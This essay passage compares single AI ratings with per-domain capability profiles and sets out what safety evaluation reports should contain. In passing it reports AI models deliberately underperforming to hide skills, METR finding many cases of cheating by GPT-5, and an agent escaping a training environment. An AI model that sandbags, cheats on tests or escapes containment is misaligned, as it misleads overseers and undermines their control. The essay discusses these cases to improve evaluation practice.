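Many developers already have safety frameworks that focus on specific capabilities rather than setting a general limit. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The frameworks then connect test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had separate thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

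When each domain has its own threshold, one high score is enough to require action. Suppose the threshold is 7 out of 10 in each of three domains. A model that scores 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one that scores 9, 3 and 3, but only the second crosses a threshold. Separate scores also help in choosing safeguards. If the second model's 9 is for breaking into computers, filters on biology questions would do little to address that risk.

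The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the danger and build a good test for it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that commitments based on capability thresholds depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

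Perplexity is a general measure of capability, so a limit on it may catch a jump that no existing test was designed to detect. Domain thresholds can catch a dangerous skill in a model whose general scores look ordinary.

### The argument for keeping scores separate

The argument for reporting several scores instead of one is that harm can come through a single skill or weakness, which an average can hide but a profile or matchup table can show.

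A single skill is most plausibly enough to make an AI dangerous when a person supplies everything else. For example, someone with money, a laboratory and bad intentions may lack only technical knowledge. A single weakness can also be enough to defeat a system when an attacker can choose where to strike, as KataGo's losses to its adversary show. The earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says that AI need not match every human ability to become very dangerous but "just needs to surpass enough of them".

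One high score is less alarming when an AI acting alone would need many skills to cause harm. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth. Its average is 74%, but its chance of completing the whole plan is under 7%. If its chance on the fifth step rises to 90%, the average rises by 16 points, while the chance of completing the plan rises ninefold, to 59%. A profile is useful here too, mainly for tracking the lowest score.

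An average hides more when skills are less closely correlated. Suppose a model has average general ability, and each of its scores in five domains combines that ability with an independent strength in the domain. If the domains correlate at 0.73, the median across Epoch AI's benchmarks, there is about a 13% chance that at least one score is a standard deviation or more above average. If they correlate at 0.22, the median for tests of safe behaviour in agents, the chance is about 50%. A single rating is therefore likely to hide more about safety behaviour than about capabilities, which a general index predicts fairly well.

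Perplexity is also an average. Suppose 1% of the test text is about virology, and a model's loss on that part falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The overall loss falls by only 0.004, about as much as it falls in nine days at the recent pace. OpenAI's sample comes from its own code, so it may contain no virology.

A profile can show a weakness that a single rating hides, but a profile of broad skills can also average away a failure, as happened with Gemini 4 Carbon's last place in Dots and Boxes. Testers need to keep the results for individual tasks. A matchup table helps mainly when systems interact or attackers can target one of them. In human votes on language models, a single rating misses so little that a full table would rarely change a decision.

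Models can also hide a skill by doing badly on purpose. Before GPT-5's release, METR checked for this by having an AI review the model's reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating. Without such a check, a score in a profile is much weaker evidence of a model's ability.

### Cherry-picking and false alarms

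Supporters of a single number can reply that a profile makes it easier for developers to pick out favorable results. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will be ahead on about ten, and its developer can advertise those ten. An index that everyone calculates in the same way makes this harder. It also takes less work to produce, because it can combine whatever scores are available, and it gives regulators one limit to enforce instead of 20.

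Whoever chooses a single index has some control over the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in AI progress in three of four metrics, so a developer or critic who reported only one could pick the metric that supported their view. Publishing the list of tests before running them and then reporting every result prevents this selective reporting, whether the results are presented as a profile or an index.

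False alarms are harder to deal with. If a model is safe in 20 domains and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. A stricter standard of 0.25% per test would reduce that to about 5%. But a test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real danger under the old standard would have only a 37% chance under the new one. Getting back to 80% would take a little more than twice as much data.

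For safety, it is usually better to accept the false alarms and respond in stages. An alarm can trigger a second test on new tasks, and only a second alarm would delay the release. With the original 5% standard, the chance of two false alarms in the same domain is 0.25%, and a real danger triggers both alarms 64% of the time. Developers need extra data only for the domains with a first alarm, and they can add temporary safeguards while they wait for that data.

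A single rating seems reasonable for tracking progress or setting a common limit on its pace, as long as developers also count what happens after pretraining. It is a poor basis for deciding that a particular model is safe to release, which should depend on separate results for each serious danger because a good average doesn't make up for one bad result.

### Weaknesses that nobody has looked for

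Neither a single rating nor a profile can reveal a weakness that no opponent or task in the pool tests. KataGo's full table of results against ordinary Go programs would have looked as reassuring as its rating.

A model that passes a long series of tests may still fail on rare occasions. If it resists 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a collection, its true failure rate on that collection could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 3,000 out of a million similar attacks would succeed. The test also doesn't measure how the model responds to kinds of attack that aren't in the collection.

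Access matters as much as the number of attempts. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a commentary on that model's release, argued that outside evaluators with shallow access may fail to bring out dangerous capabilities that users find later. Users have much more time and can apply techniques invented after the release. As a contrast to shallow access, the commentary pointed to Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

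An incident sometimes reveals a problem before a rating does. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training environment. The escape prompted the pause, rather than a score crossing a limit.

### What a useful report would contain

The most basic item is the pairwise table behind the rating, with the number of wins, draws and losses for each pair. Counts are better than percentages because they show how much evidence there is. If two systems never met, testers should leave that pair blank rather than fill it with the rating's prediction. If systems take tests instead of playing each other, the equivalent is a table of each system's score on every task.

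Readers also need to know which versions of each model were tested, with what settings and how much computing power, who chose the prompts or opponents, and who judged the results. Including near-copies of a model, or matching some pairs more often than others, can change which model ranks first, so a report should show how the ranking changes when testers drop groups of related models or give every pair equal weight. Each result and rating needs a margin of error.

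A report should list the worst results separately and state how many results the testers searched to find them. Otherwise, a bad result due to chance can look like a weakness. Suppose a model is exactly evenly matched with each of 30 opponents, and each matchup is judged by 33 votes. The model's lowest observed win rate will typically be about 32%. Testers should therefore repeat the worst matchups with new data before calling them weaknesses, and report both sets of results.

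Leaderboards omit the effort spent searching for failures more often than anything else. A useful account would give the hours of work, the computing power, the testers' access to the model, the methods they tried and why they stopped. A six-month search that finds nothing is more reassuring than an afternoon's search that finds nothing. For KataGo, readers would have learned more from one line giving the adversary's training compute and win rate than from the rating.

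Some of this information is sensitive, and developers control most of it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic reported separate measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

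Such access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the assessment they have to take on trust.
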